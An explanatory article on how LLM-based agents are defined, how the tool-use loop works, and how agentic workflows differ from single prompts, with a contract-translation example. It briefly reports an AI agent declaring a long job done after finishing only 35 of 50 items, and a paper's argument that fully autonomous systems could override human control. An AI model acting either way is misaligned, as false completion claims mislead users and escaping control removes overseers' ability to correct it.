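# LLM-based agents: definitions, components and multi-agent architectures, and how agentic workflows differ from a single prompt

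## Language models, prompts and the older idea of an agent

An LLM-based agent is a computer system built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It works through a task in several steps and usually acts on something outside itself, for instance by searching the web or editing files. "Agentic workflow" is a broader term for any arrangement in which software calls a model more than once to complete one task. Both differ from the simplest use of a model, in which a person sends one prompt and gets one answer. Current definitions of "agent" conflict, and the word is much older than LLMs.

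A company needs a Spanish translation of one sentence in an English supply contract: "The Supplier shall indemnify the Customer for any loss caused by late delivery." It can get this translation from a language model in several ways. Someone can paste the sentence into a chat window and ask for a translation. A programmer can write a script that asks a model for a draft, then for criticism of the draft, then for a corrected version. Or several copies of a model, instructed to act as translator, lawyer and editor, can pass drafts among themselves until they produce a final version.

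### One call to a model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To produce text, software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. "Large" refers to the size of the neural network that makes the predictions. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

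A token is the unit of text a language model works with, either a word or part of one. Most English words are single tokens, but words in other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. Developers measure the length of a text in tokens and usually price it by the token too.

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. Prompting works because an answer is a likely continuation of a question, but models trained only to continue text did not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a GPT model received "Translate to French: The small dog" and, instead of translating, continued in English with the dog crossing the road. Developers fixed this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses,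 including translations.

A call is one request to a model. The model receives text and generates tokens until it produces a special end marker. The network runs once for each token, and nothing from outside enters the text between the first token and the last. A thirty-token translation takes thirty passes through the network but is still one call. These repeated passes form a loop, which is easy to confuse with the loops people mean when they talk about agents.

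The user's message is rarely the whole input. The operator of a chat service puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions about role and tone. For Anthropic's Claude, this prompt runs to thousands of tokens. All of the input has to fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account in one call. Windows now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, enough for the whole supply contract and several earlier ones. But a call doesn't change the model's parameters, and the model retains nothing from the prompt after the conversation ends. For a second call to build on the first, software has to save the first answer and include it in the second prompt.

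Developers call that software the harness. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, defines the harness as the loop of code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and ends the run. A tool call is a structured request, such as a search query, that the model writes and the surrounding software executes. The glossary uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format. Many writers ignore this distinction and use "harness" for all the software around the model, including the code that stores its history.

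### How much fits into a single prompt

The simplest prompt contains only an instruction and the clause, which researchers call zero-shot prompting. A few-shot prompt adds demonstrations, such as three clauses from earlier contracts with their approved Spanish versions. Jurafsky and Martin advise keeping the number small, because each added example helps less and the model begins to follow the examples too closely. They also cite a finding that demonstrations with wrong answers can still improve results, apparently because examples mostly convey what the task is and what the output should look like. It is doubtful that this carries over to contract translation, since a sample clause may contain the very term the translation requires.

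In chain-of-thought prompting, the demonstrations include intermediate steps, and the model writes out similar steps before its answer. With the contract clause, it might first write that "shall" imposes a duty and then choose a Spanish verb form that does the same. Current models write out such steps without any demonstration. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics, and reward correct answers. Such a model can generate thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, including drafts and revisions, before it gives the Spanish sentence.

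A prompt that asks for both a draft and a revision in one response is still one call, and so still single-model prompting. No code runs between the draft and the revision, and the model receives no dictionary entry or search result along the way. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who helped to popularise the word "agentic", described prompting a model once as clearly not an agent in a 2024 post that Bent (2025) quotes in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. This boundary is useful because anyone with access to the code can check it by counting calls. It can look arbitrary, though, since one long chain of reasoning may do the same work as three short prompts.

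### Scoring a translation

Whether three calls produce better Spanish than one is hard to measure because a sentence has many good translations. Koehn (2024), in *Machine Translation*, shows ten English versions of a single Chinese sentence about airport security, all worded differently. In one, Israel is "in charge of the security at this airport", and in another, "Israeli officials" are responsible for it.

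Human raters usually judge adequacy and fluency separately. Adequacy is how well the translation conveys the meaning of the original. Popovic (2023) insists in *(Machine) Translation Evaluation* that raters must see the original to judge adequacy, and adds that a translation that loses the meaning has failed in its purpose. Fluency is how naturally the text reads, which a Spanish speaker can judge without knowing any English. In contracts, a translation can be fluent but inadequate, and the mistake can be expensive. For example, "El Proveedor podrá indemnizar al Cliente" is faultless Spanish, but it means that the Supplier *may* indemnify the Customer, which turns a duty into an option.

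Human rating is slow, so researchers also use automatic scores. The oldest still in wide use is BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It counts how many runs of one to four words in a translation also occur in a reference, a translation a human made beforehand. Suppose the reference for the clause is "El Proveedor indemnizará al Cliente por cualquier pérdida causada por la entrega tardía." The first candidate wrongly has "podrá indemnizar" for "indemnizará" but is otherwise identical. The second is correct but worded differently: "El Proveedor resarcirá al Cliente de toda pérdida que se derive del retraso en la entrega." Ignoring punctuation, the matches are as follows.

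| Length of run | Wrong version ("podrá indemnizar") | Correct version ("resarcirá") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12 of 14 | 7 of 16 |
| 2 words | 10 of 13 | 3 of 15 |
| 3 words | 8 of 12 | 0 of 14 |
| 4 words | 7 of 11 | 0 of 13 |

BLEU is the geometric mean of the four fractions, multiplied by a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 to p4 are the fractions in a column. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 for a translation at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) for a shorter one, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation. Both candidates are longer than the reference, so BP is 1. The wrong version scores about 0.73, or 73 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The correct version scores zero, because a single zero fraction makes the whole product zero. BLEU is unsuitable for single sentences,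 and researchers normally pool the counts over hundreds or thousands of them, which removes the zeros. Pooling doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that BLEU penalizes a changed duty less than a change of vocabulary.

COMET, from 2020, is a neural network that takes in the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference, and outputs a number. Its developers trained it to reproduce human ratings, so a synonym such as "resarcirá" need not lower the score. However, COMET scores are hard to interpret because they have no unit and, unlike with BLEU, nobody can trace a one-point drop to a particular word.

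For contracts, the most informative scheme is probably Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained annotators mark each error in the text and assign it a category, such as accuracy, terminology, fluency or style, and a severity. Under a common weighting, a minor error counts for one point and a major error for five. An annotator would mark "podrá" as an accuracy error of at least major severity and would find nothing to mark in the version with "resarcirá". Annotation is expensive, so many comparisons of translation systems rely on BLEU and COMET alone. But annotation matters more as the systems improve. Jurafsky and Martin report that machine translation is sometimes as good as professional work or better, and at that level two systems may differ by only a handful of words like "podrá".

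### Agents before language models

Bent traces the first indexed use of "agent" in artificial intelligence to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues, who described a unit of computation as an active agent that plays its role on cue, following a script. Some twenty years later, Hewitt remarked at a workshop that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of the field. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated the remark in *Intelligent agents*, a survey that later writers still cite. They wrote that disagreement about terms hardly matters if people are building useful things, but that a word nobody discusses may become a "noise" term.

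The broadest of the older definitions comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, also from 1995, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every program meets this definition if whatever supplies its input and receives its output counts as an environment, input counts as sensing and output counts as acting. On that reading, a single call that translates the contract clause qualifies too. Russell and Norvig might not have objected, since they offered the notion as a tool for analysing systems and said it was not meant to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

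Wooldridge and Jennings asked for more, and in two grades. Their weak notion of agency, which they thought fairly uncontentious, has four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
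- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- proactiveness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, beyond merely responding.

Researchers who use the stronger notion also describe or build the system in terms of mental concepts such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. These concepts can be applied even to very simple devices. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can coherently be treated as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent but absurd, and Shoham's explanation was that it adds nothing to the simpler mechanical account we already have. For a complicated system, a mechanical account may exist but be useless in practice, as it would be to explain why a menu appeared on a screen by tracing the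 circuitry. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for a system whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs and desires. Agency then depends partly on how well the observer understands the machine, which is awkward for a regulator or buyer who wants to know whether a given product is an agent.

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that separated agents from ordinary programs without referring to minds. They reviewed ten existing definitions and suspected that each reflected the examples its author had in mind. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. Goals that a designer built in count as an agenda. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it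 runs once and then waits to be called again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the writer types might qualify. A single call to a language model for a translation closely resembles the payroll program.

A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. They accepted that a bacterium qualifies too, since any definition has borderline cases, but conceded that the class was too large to be of much use until one adds further properties. The thermostat presumably doesn't qualify under the weak notion of agency, which requires communication. Franklin and Graesser treated communication as optional. They even counted a file-maintenance program called Sumpy as a multi-agent system, although its four parts,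 which wander through the files, compress them, back them up and put the program to sleep, hardly communicate.

The question of how much of this carries over to language models irritates some of the people who built the older field. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) regard "agentic" as a new buzzword for long-established work and warn that newcomers may be reinventing it badly. They concede one fundamental difference. Programmers wrote out the beliefs, goals and plans of a traditional agent explicitly, whereas an LLM agent's behaviour comes from its training, prompts, memory and tools, and nobody can easily inspect what the training put there. In 1996, Franklin and Graesser listed "flexible", meaning that a system's actions are not scripted, among the properties an agent may have or lack. Treating it as optional was reasonable then, but it is the property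 people argue about now that a model can choose the next step itself.

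## Definitions by who chooses the next step

Many people who build systems on language models call a system an agent if the model chooses the next step, rather than following an order a programmer set beforehand. Programmers use the term control flow for the order in which a program's steps run and for whatever decides that order.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) gives a definition that other builders still quote. It divides what it calls "agentic systems" into workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A workflow in Anthropic's sense is therefore a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of steps before the system receives any input.

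LangChain, a company that sells tools for building such systems, uses nearly the same criterion. Its *What is an agent?* defines an agent as a program that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow". LangChain immediately acknowledged that this includes a program in which a model reads each message and sends it down one of two paths, which is far from the autonomous, human-like system that people tend to imagine. The company has kept the definition, and Ou (2026) repeated it for LangChain almost word for word in *What is an AI agent?* in July 2026.

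The programmer and blogger Simon Willison avoided the word "agent" for a couple of years because everyone who used it seemed to mean something different. Willison asked people on Twitter for definitions, received 211, and had Google's Gemini model sort them into 13 groups. The number of groups means little, since a model did the sorting and the sample was whoever happened to answer. In September 2025, Willison settled on a definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025): an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The definition includes a goal because the loop has to stop at some point. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, since one model can set a goal for another. The definition also doesn't mention memory. The earlier steps stay in the conversation and serve as short-term memory,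 and a developer who wants long-term memory can add it as another tool.

This definition is narrower than LangChain's, because a program that routes a message once has no loop. Anthropic had also moved to it by September 2025, when its *Effective context engineering for AI agents* described agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" and reported that the field was converging on that idea. Willison still used the same definition in March 2026, in *What is agentic engineering?*

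### The loop, step by step

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations. For a single agent they come to this:

a_t = π(h_t)

o_t = E(a_t)

h_(t+1) = h_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t)

Here h_t is the history at step t, starting with the task description, h_0. The decision function π, in practice the language model, maps the history to an action a_t, which is a tool call with its parameters. E is the environment the tool call reaches, such as a database, a website or a folder of files, and o_t is the observation it returns. The sign ⊕ means "append". If the history outgrows the context window, the software truncates it.

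The equations include no stopping condition, so the harness has to end the run. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the usual exit conditions: the model replies without a tool call, it calls a tool reserved for the final output, an error occurs, or the run reaches a maximum number of turns.

Suppose the company that needs its supply contract in Spanish gives a model three tools. The tool search_termbase looks up the company's approved translations, save_draft stores a version, and check_terms compares the stored version with the termbase. A run on the indemnity clause might go like this.

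| t | Action a_t | Observation o_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | search_termbase("indemnify") | Approved term: "indemnizar" |
| 1 | save_draft("El Proveedor indemnizará al Cliente por cualquier pérdida causada por el retraso en la entrega.") | Saved |
| 2 | check_terms() | "late delivery": approved term "entrega tardía" not found in draft |
| 3 | save_draft("El Proveedor indemnizará al Cliente por cualquier pérdida causada por la entrega tardía.") | Saved |
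| 4 | No tool call; the model returns the corrected sentence | Run ends |

By t = 3 the history holds the task, the termbase entry, the first draft and the failed check, and the model writes its correction from these. The program does not require a correction after a failed check. The model could have looked up "late delivery" at the start, which would have saved two steps. It could also have stopped after the first draft, and in this run it did stop without checking its correction.

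The whole program behind the table is short:

```
history = task
repeat at most 20 times:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains no tool call: return output
    history = history + output + run_tool(output)
```

A fixed workflow for the same clause could use the same termbase and the same check:

```
terms    = search_termbase(every term in the clause)
draft    = model("Translate with these terms", clause, terms)
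problems = check_terms(draft)
if problems:
    draft = model("Correct these problems", draft, problems)
return draft
```

The fixed workflow calls the model once or twice and always checks the first draft. The model's text still affects what happens next, since a bad draft leads to a correction, but the programmer wrote that rule. The drawback is that the program can do only what the programmer foresaw. If the termbase has two approved words for "loss", one for Spain and one for Mexico, an agent with a suitable tool can look up which law governs the contract, while the fixed workflow passes both words to the model without looking this up.

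Strictly speaking, the agent's loop is also a predefined code path, since its five lines never change. It differs in that the model's output determines which tool runs, with what input and how many times.

Commercial systems have parts that match the equations quite closely. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with a session, which is an append-only log, a harness, which runs the loop, and a sandbox, where the model can run code and edit files. These correspond roughly to h, the loop and part of E. Because the log holds everything that has happened, a new harness can resume from the last recorded event if the old one crashes. The match isn't exact, because the harness may give the model only a selection or summary of the log, so π often works from less than the full history.

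### The argument for drawing the line there

Builders rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it goes roughly as follows.

1. A system's cost, predictability and errors depend on who chooses the next step.
2. Anyone can find out who chooses by reading the code.
3. A definition for builders should track a difference that matters to them and that they can check.
4. So the line between agents and other systems belongs where the choice passes from code to model.

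The claim about cost, predictability and errors rests mostly on experience. Anthropic says that workflows are more predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks, and that the autonomy of agents brings higher costs and the possibility of compounding errors. It based this on work with dozens of teams and gave no measurements. The difference in predictability is clear without measurements from the two programs above, because one makes at most two calls and the other makes up to twenty, with the number unknown beforehand.

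The case is weaker for errors. If each step goes right with probability 0.98 and no later step repairs a mistake, a run of twenty steps is free of mistakes with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67, whether an agent chooses the steps or they are a fixed chain of prompts. An agent can also repair its mistakes, as the model did at t = 3. Code control usefully guarantees that certain checks happen, but the number of steps and the quality of the checks probably matter at least as much as who chooses the steps.

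Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives better evidence on errors, drawn from problems that Anthropic found in its own product. When Claude directs a long job turn by turn, it may stop early and declare the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It may also lose track of a constraint as the harness repeatedly summarises a long history. A script that loops over all 50 items won't leave out the last 15. But such scripts often use more tokens, according to the same post, so a fixed order isn't necessarily cheap. An agent isn't necessarily expensive either. Kim and colleagues show one that builds a wall in a Minecraft planning task with three actions: it looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts. What a run costs is therefore only loosely linked to who chooses the next step, and predictability is the best-supported part of the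 claim.

Someone reading the code can mostly tell who chooses the next step, but the code shows only what the model may do. OpenAI's guide illustrates its run loop by asking an agent for the capital of the USA. A model can answer that without calling a tool, in which case the loop ends after one call and the run is no different from single-model prompting. "Agent" therefore describes the program, and some of its runs will involve no choice of steps.

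The prompt can also specify the order of the steps. A developer can give the model the three translation tools and tell it to always search the termbase, then draft, then check. The code then contains an open loop, but the model will nearly always follow the same sequence. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, part of the documentation for its programming agent Claude Code, includes a table that lists who decides what runs next. For saved instructions of this kind, which Anthropic calls skills, the table lists "Claude, following the prompt".

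Dynamic workflows, which that documentation also describes, are harder to classify. A user describes a large job, Claude writes a script for it, and separate software executes the script. For a folder of 300 contracts, the script might start one subagent (a separate model instance with its own context) to list the files and then one per file to translate it. Anthropic's entry for who decides what runs next is "The script". That is accurate while the script runs, but the model wrote the script for this one job, and each subagent may still choose its own tool calls. If the user saves the script and runs it again later, it is an ordinary fixed workflow.

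When a model writes the script for a run, the code still shows who chooses the next step, provided the time and level are specified. The model chooses the order of steps when it writes the script, the script fixes that order during the run, and a subagent makes further choices within each step. Users can read the script before they approve it, so this arrangement is easier to inspect than a model deciding turn by turn. However, the system does not fit a single category, because the answer depends on the time and level.

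### Orchestrators, chatbots and shared control

Even if the premises hold, the distinction classifies some systems oddly. An orchestrator is a model instance that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic lists this arrangement as one of its five workflow patterns, although it also explains that the orchestrator determines the subtasks from the input instead of having them defined in advance. Given a sixty-page contract, it might create eight subtasks or thirty. By LangChain's definition, a model that makes this choice is deciding control flow.

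Anthropic could answer that code still fixes the stages, because the program always divides the task, delegates the parts and combines the results, and the model decides only how many parts there are and what they contain. That is a fair defence of an orchestrator that divides the task once, although nobody knows the number of calls before the run. But many orchestrators do more than divide once. In a translation example in OpenAI's guide, a manager model is asked for "hello" in Spanish, French and Italian and calls one translation agent per language as a tool. This manager can read the results and call again, which makes it an agent on any of the builders' definitions. The useful distinction between orchestrators is therefore whether they can choose another step after seeing a result.

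Some ordinary chatbots are agents by Willison's definition, because they are models running tools in a loop to achieve a goal. For example, a chatbot with web search that is asked how Spanish contracts usually render "indemnify" might search, read the results, search again with better terms and answer. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a developer tutorial, instead says that a chatbot-like system that answers questions doesn't really count as an agent, but starts to count once it is connected to other systems and takes action.

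The simplest reply is to accept that chatbots became small agents when they gained search. The label makes almost no difference to builders, who have to cap the number of searches and deal with misleading web pages either way. It can mislead everyone else, since people who hear "agent" may expect something that can act on their behalf. Whether a system can do that depends on its tools rather than on the loop. The writer Chip Huyen, whose guide appears in Willison's collection *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, separates read-only actions from write actions. A model that can only search a termbase may run in the same loop as one that can email the signed contract to the customer, but only the second can commit the company to anything.

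Control can also be shared. Ou splits it into three questions: who decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and what steps are available. In the termbase run, the model decided the wording and the order of the steps, but a programmer had chosen the three tools and set the limit of twenty turns. A lawyer might also have to approve the result. Ou advises that the answer is "usually a blend", with code controlling steps whose requirements are clear and the model controlling those where the program has to interpret free text or choose an action. LangChain accounts for shared control by treating agenticness as a matter of degree.

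Another option is to keep the sharp line but apply it to each part of a system. A translation service might use fixed code to split a contract into clauses, an agent to research the difficult ones, and fixed code to put the document back together. A developer who knows which parts are fixed and which are agents can budget for and test each one properly, without needing a single label for the whole service. The fixed parts need tests that check their output. The agent also needs to be run several times on the same input and have its intermediate steps checked, as LangChain recommends, because two runs may take different routes.

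### Definitions by outcome

OpenAI usually defines agents by what they do for the user. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced Operator, which uses a web browser on customers' behalf, and defined agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". Willison recorded this definition and nearly identical wording from an October 2025 press pack, and complained that OpenAI kept confusing the term's meaning. OpenAI also sells a browser product called ChatGPT agent and publishes an Agents SDK, a code library that fits the "tools in a loop" definition much more closely.

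OpenAI's written definitions vary too. The practical guide defines agents by outcome, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", but then excludes any application that doesn't use its model to control how the work proceeds. The developer tutorial's definition requires instructions, guardrails and tools with which to act for the user. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes a system that plans, decides and acts independently within guardrails set by people. Guardrails are good practice, but it is strange to make them part of the definition. Read literally, that requirement excludes a system with powerful tools and no restrictions, which is the system a regulator would most want the word to cover.

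Definitions based on outcome and definitions based on control flow can classify the same system differently. A fixed workflow that runs every night, translates any new contracts and emails the Spanish versions works independently for its user, although a programmer chose every step. An agent whose harness asks for permission before each tool call chooses all its own steps but does very little independently. Operator often asked users to confirm before it continued, yet OpenAI presented it as its first agent. "Independently" needs a measure, such as how long a system works without a person or what share of its actions someone approves, and OpenAI's definitions don't include one.

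Outcome is still the right thing for a buyer to look at, since the buyer may never see the code. Anthropic mentions that several companies charge for automated customer support only when it resolves the customer's problem. A contract on those terms has to define what counts as resolved, but it doesn't have to specify who chooses the steps. Control flow is much more useful than outcome to a developer deciding how to test a system or what to log.

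In business, "agent" often means something more ambitious, a replacement for a member of staff. Willison noticed that companies speak of customer support agents and then expect marketing, sales and accounting agents to follow. Some researchers think of agents similarly. In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy suggested thinking of an agent as an employee or intern that one would hire. He concluded that agents didn't yet work and would need about a decade, mainly because they couldn't learn continually or use computers well enough. One day earlier, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, by which he meant LLMs that run tools in a loop. The two positions are compatible because they rely on different definitions of "agent".

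The staff sense of "agent" is useful in planning. A manager who wants to know whether a translation department can do without its junior translators has to consider their whole jobs, including tasks such as remembering last year's contract and asking the right colleague. The manager can't judge that by counting loops. As the technologist Boris Mann said in May 2026, in a remark Willison recorded, having "11 AI agents" means about as much as having 11 spreadsheets.

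In 2025 Willison called this kind of agent science fiction, arguing that a person can take responsibility for a mistake, while it makes no sense to put a program on a performance improvement plan. Better models weaken Karpathy's argument but not this one. Still, it proves less than Willison wanted, because a company can hand all of a translator's work to a system and make the head of the legal department answer for the result. If the Spanish contract then wrongly says "podrá" ("may"), the customer still has someone to complain to, although that person may never have read the clause.

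## Definitions by minimum conditions and by degree

Checking control flow requires access to the code, and definitions based on outcomes lack an agreed measure of independence. Some researchers instead define agents by their properties, regardless of how the program is arranged. They may list minimum conditions that a system must meet to count as an agent, or they may treat the properties as matters of degree, so that one system can be more of an agent than another. Governments and standards bodies now write their own definitions, and in China filing requirements and product recalls may depend on the wording.

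### Minimum conditions

Bent argues for a floor because research on "agents" has become hard to compare. At one AI conference, one team used the word for language models that make medical decisions in a hierarchy, and another used it for programs that learn hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning. A result about either system tells a reader very little about the other. Bent's floor has three conditions, and an agent must meet all of them:

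- effect on an environment: the system can take actions that "meaningfully and persistently alter its environment", and other parts of the system or outside observers can detect the change;
- goal-directed behaviour: the system pursues an objective by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts its goals to what it finds;
- state awareness: the system keeps a representation of its environment, updates it, uses it in decisions and retains it between interactions.

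A basic chatbot does not meet Bent's conditions because it turns input into output and changes nothing else. The conditions don't require a language model or specify who chooses the next step, so Bent can count a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent.

Bent doesn't apply the three minimum conditions consistently. Bent excludes static expert systems, which answer questions from hand-written rules, partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of the conditions, and Bent accepts the vacuum cleaner while describing it as unable to improve with experience. Excluding expert systems may still be right, since most of them only give answers and don't affect an environment.

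*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical work with no experiments, sets a more demanding minimum. An agent must have five elements, at least in partial form: standing intent, perception of the situation, appraisal of what matters in it, selection among permitted behaviours, and feedback that revises the other four.

Suppose the company with the supply contract wants a system to keep its Spanish contracts in step with the English originals. That commitment is the standing intent, and it persists while nothing happens. When a lawyer edits the English text, the system perceives the change. Appraisal separates a moved comma from a change of "shall" to "may". The system then selects a response, and the lawyer's corrections influence what it does next time. In simplified form, the selection rule is

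b* = arg max V(b), for b in the permitted set

where V(b) is the expected value of behaviour b in the current situation. The permitted set includes waiting and doing nothing, so a system that decides not to interrupt the lawyer has still selected a behaviour. The rule picks the best permitted option even if a forbidden one would score higher.

Dias Ferreira excludes the thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser had accepted as an agent. It reacts when the temperature crosses a fixed threshold, but it appraises nothing and has no alternatives to choose from. A system that acts only on command can still qualify. What it lacks is the ability to decide whether now is the time to act, which Dias Ferreira treats as a further achievement above the floor. A commitment may lead to action when

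λ > ϑ

where λ is how ready the commitment is to surface and ϑ is a bar that depends on the context. Risk, uncertainty and the cost of interrupting someone raise the bar, and urgency lowers it. A changed duty on the day before signature might clear it during a meeting, while a moved comma would have to wait.

The word "partial" causes difficulty here. A language model that reads the edited clause and writes "this turns a duty into an option" has arguably appraised the change, but a sceptic could reply that it has only produced likely text. Dias Ferreira answers that an element counts because of its role in organising behaviour. This suggests testing whether the system handles a trivial edit differently from a serious one. But a hand-written rule that looks for the word "shall" would also pass, so someone still has to decide how much appraisal is enough.

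### Agenticness as a matter of degree

Bent and Dias Ferreira both set minimum conditions, but they also allow systems that meet those conditions to be agentic to different degrees. Bent calls this degree "agenticness" and avoids "agency", which carries philosophical claims about acting intentionally. Other writers define agents by degree alone.

An influential definition by degree comes from OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit et al., 2023), which grades a system by how far it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Its four dimensions are adaptability, goal complexity, environmental complexity and independent execution.

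Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, chose different criteria because they were looking for sources of harm. They ask to what extent a system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), whether its actions affect the world without a human in between (directness of impact), to what extent it behaves as if pursuing an objective (goal-directedness), and whether it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period (long-term planning).

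*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) groups the properties into three clusters: environment and goals, user interface and supervision, and system design. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses autonomy, efficacy (the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks a system can handle). Bent uses five dimensions.

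| Theme | Shavit | Chan | Kapoor | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Independent execution | Directness of impact | User interface and supervision | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Goals | Goal complexity | Underspecification, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Environment and goals | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Environment | Environmental complexity | | Environment and goals | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
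| Change over time | Adaptability | | | | Learning and adaptation, temporal coherence |
| Other | | | System design | Generality | |

All five accounts include goals and freedom from supervision, and they differ mostly in what else they measure. Kapoor and colleagues' system design criterion covers how a system is built, so a system scores higher if it uses tools or lets the model direct control flow. Generality distinguishes an assistant that does many jobs passably from a program that plays one game superbly. Bent's temporal coherence means keeping a consistent, updated record over time, which long tasks need.

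Even entries in the same row can measure different things. Bent treats independent execution and directness of impact as versions of one idea, but a system can have the first without the second. For example, a system might translate contracts without supervision and leave every translation for a lawyer to approve, so it executes independently but its impact is indirect. For someone concerned about harm to customers, the lawyer's approval matters more than the lack of supervision during translation.

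Bent grades each dimension as threshold, intermediate or advanced. An LLM-based personal assistant that books travel and makes calls is intermediate on every dimension except learning, where it only reaches the threshold. The vacuum cleaner matches the assistant on autonomy and temporal coherence but is graded lower on environment and goals. The assistant is at least as high on every dimension, so it is more agentic on any reasonable reading.

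Many pairs of systems don't line up so neatly. Suppose a nightly translator emails Spanish contracts straight to customers, while a research system spends hours comparing legal terms but reports only to a lawyer. On a scale of 1 to 3, give the translator 3 for directness of impact and 1 for planning, and give the research system the reverse. A single score needs weights:

score = w × impact + (1 − w) × planning

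With w at 0.5, both systems score 2. With w at 0.7, the translator scores 2.4 and the research system 1.6, and with w at 0.3 the scores are reversed. A regulator worried about third parties and a laboratory measuring capability can therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders even if they agree on the facts. A profile with one grade per dimension avoids this problem, but it often leaves unclear which system is "more" of an agent.

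None of the five lists includes authority. Bent quotes a proposal by Richard Whitt of the GLIA Foundation to measure it separately as "agentiality", the degree to which a user has authorised a system to represent them. Dias Ferreira represents authority as a mandate, a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. Dias Ferreira calls an agent with a mandate "delegated" and one without "autonomous". A self-driving car is therefore delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives alone. This conflicts with everyday usage, but it separates a system's ability to sign a contract from its permission to do so.

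### Levels of control

A scale of levels reduces the dimensions to a single ordering. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) adapt such a scale from earlier work by Roucher and colleagues. Their scale ranks systems by how much control passes from people to the model.

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on program flow | Everything |
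| Router | Determines basic program flow | How functions work |
| Tool call | Determines how functions run | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

The levels are easy to apply because each comes with a line or two of example code. Mitchell and colleagues say that people control which functions run at the tool-call level, but in the sample code the model chooses both the tool and its inputs. They define an AI agent as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", where the same action may have different results. A simple processor makes no plans, so systems at the bottom of their scale of agents don't meet this definition.

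Mitchell and colleagues use the ladder to argue that nobody should build systems at its top level, because risks to people rise as users give up control and a system at that level could override human control altogether. They gathered claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and research, and sorted the benefits and risks by the value affected. For accuracy, they expect a model's errors to compound as it takes more steps, and for assistiveness, they expect benefits and risks to grow together. Their assessment is based on reasoning and does not include measured rates of harm at each level.

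What the proposed ban covers depends heavily on how one reads the top level. In the table, an agent reaches that level by writing and running new code. In the text, it must do so "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run code, often inside a sandbox or with a person approving commands, so the table's wording would ban them, while the text would probably allow them. The text is surely closer to what Mitchell and colleagues want, since they favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, but it is then hard to say what counts as a constraint.

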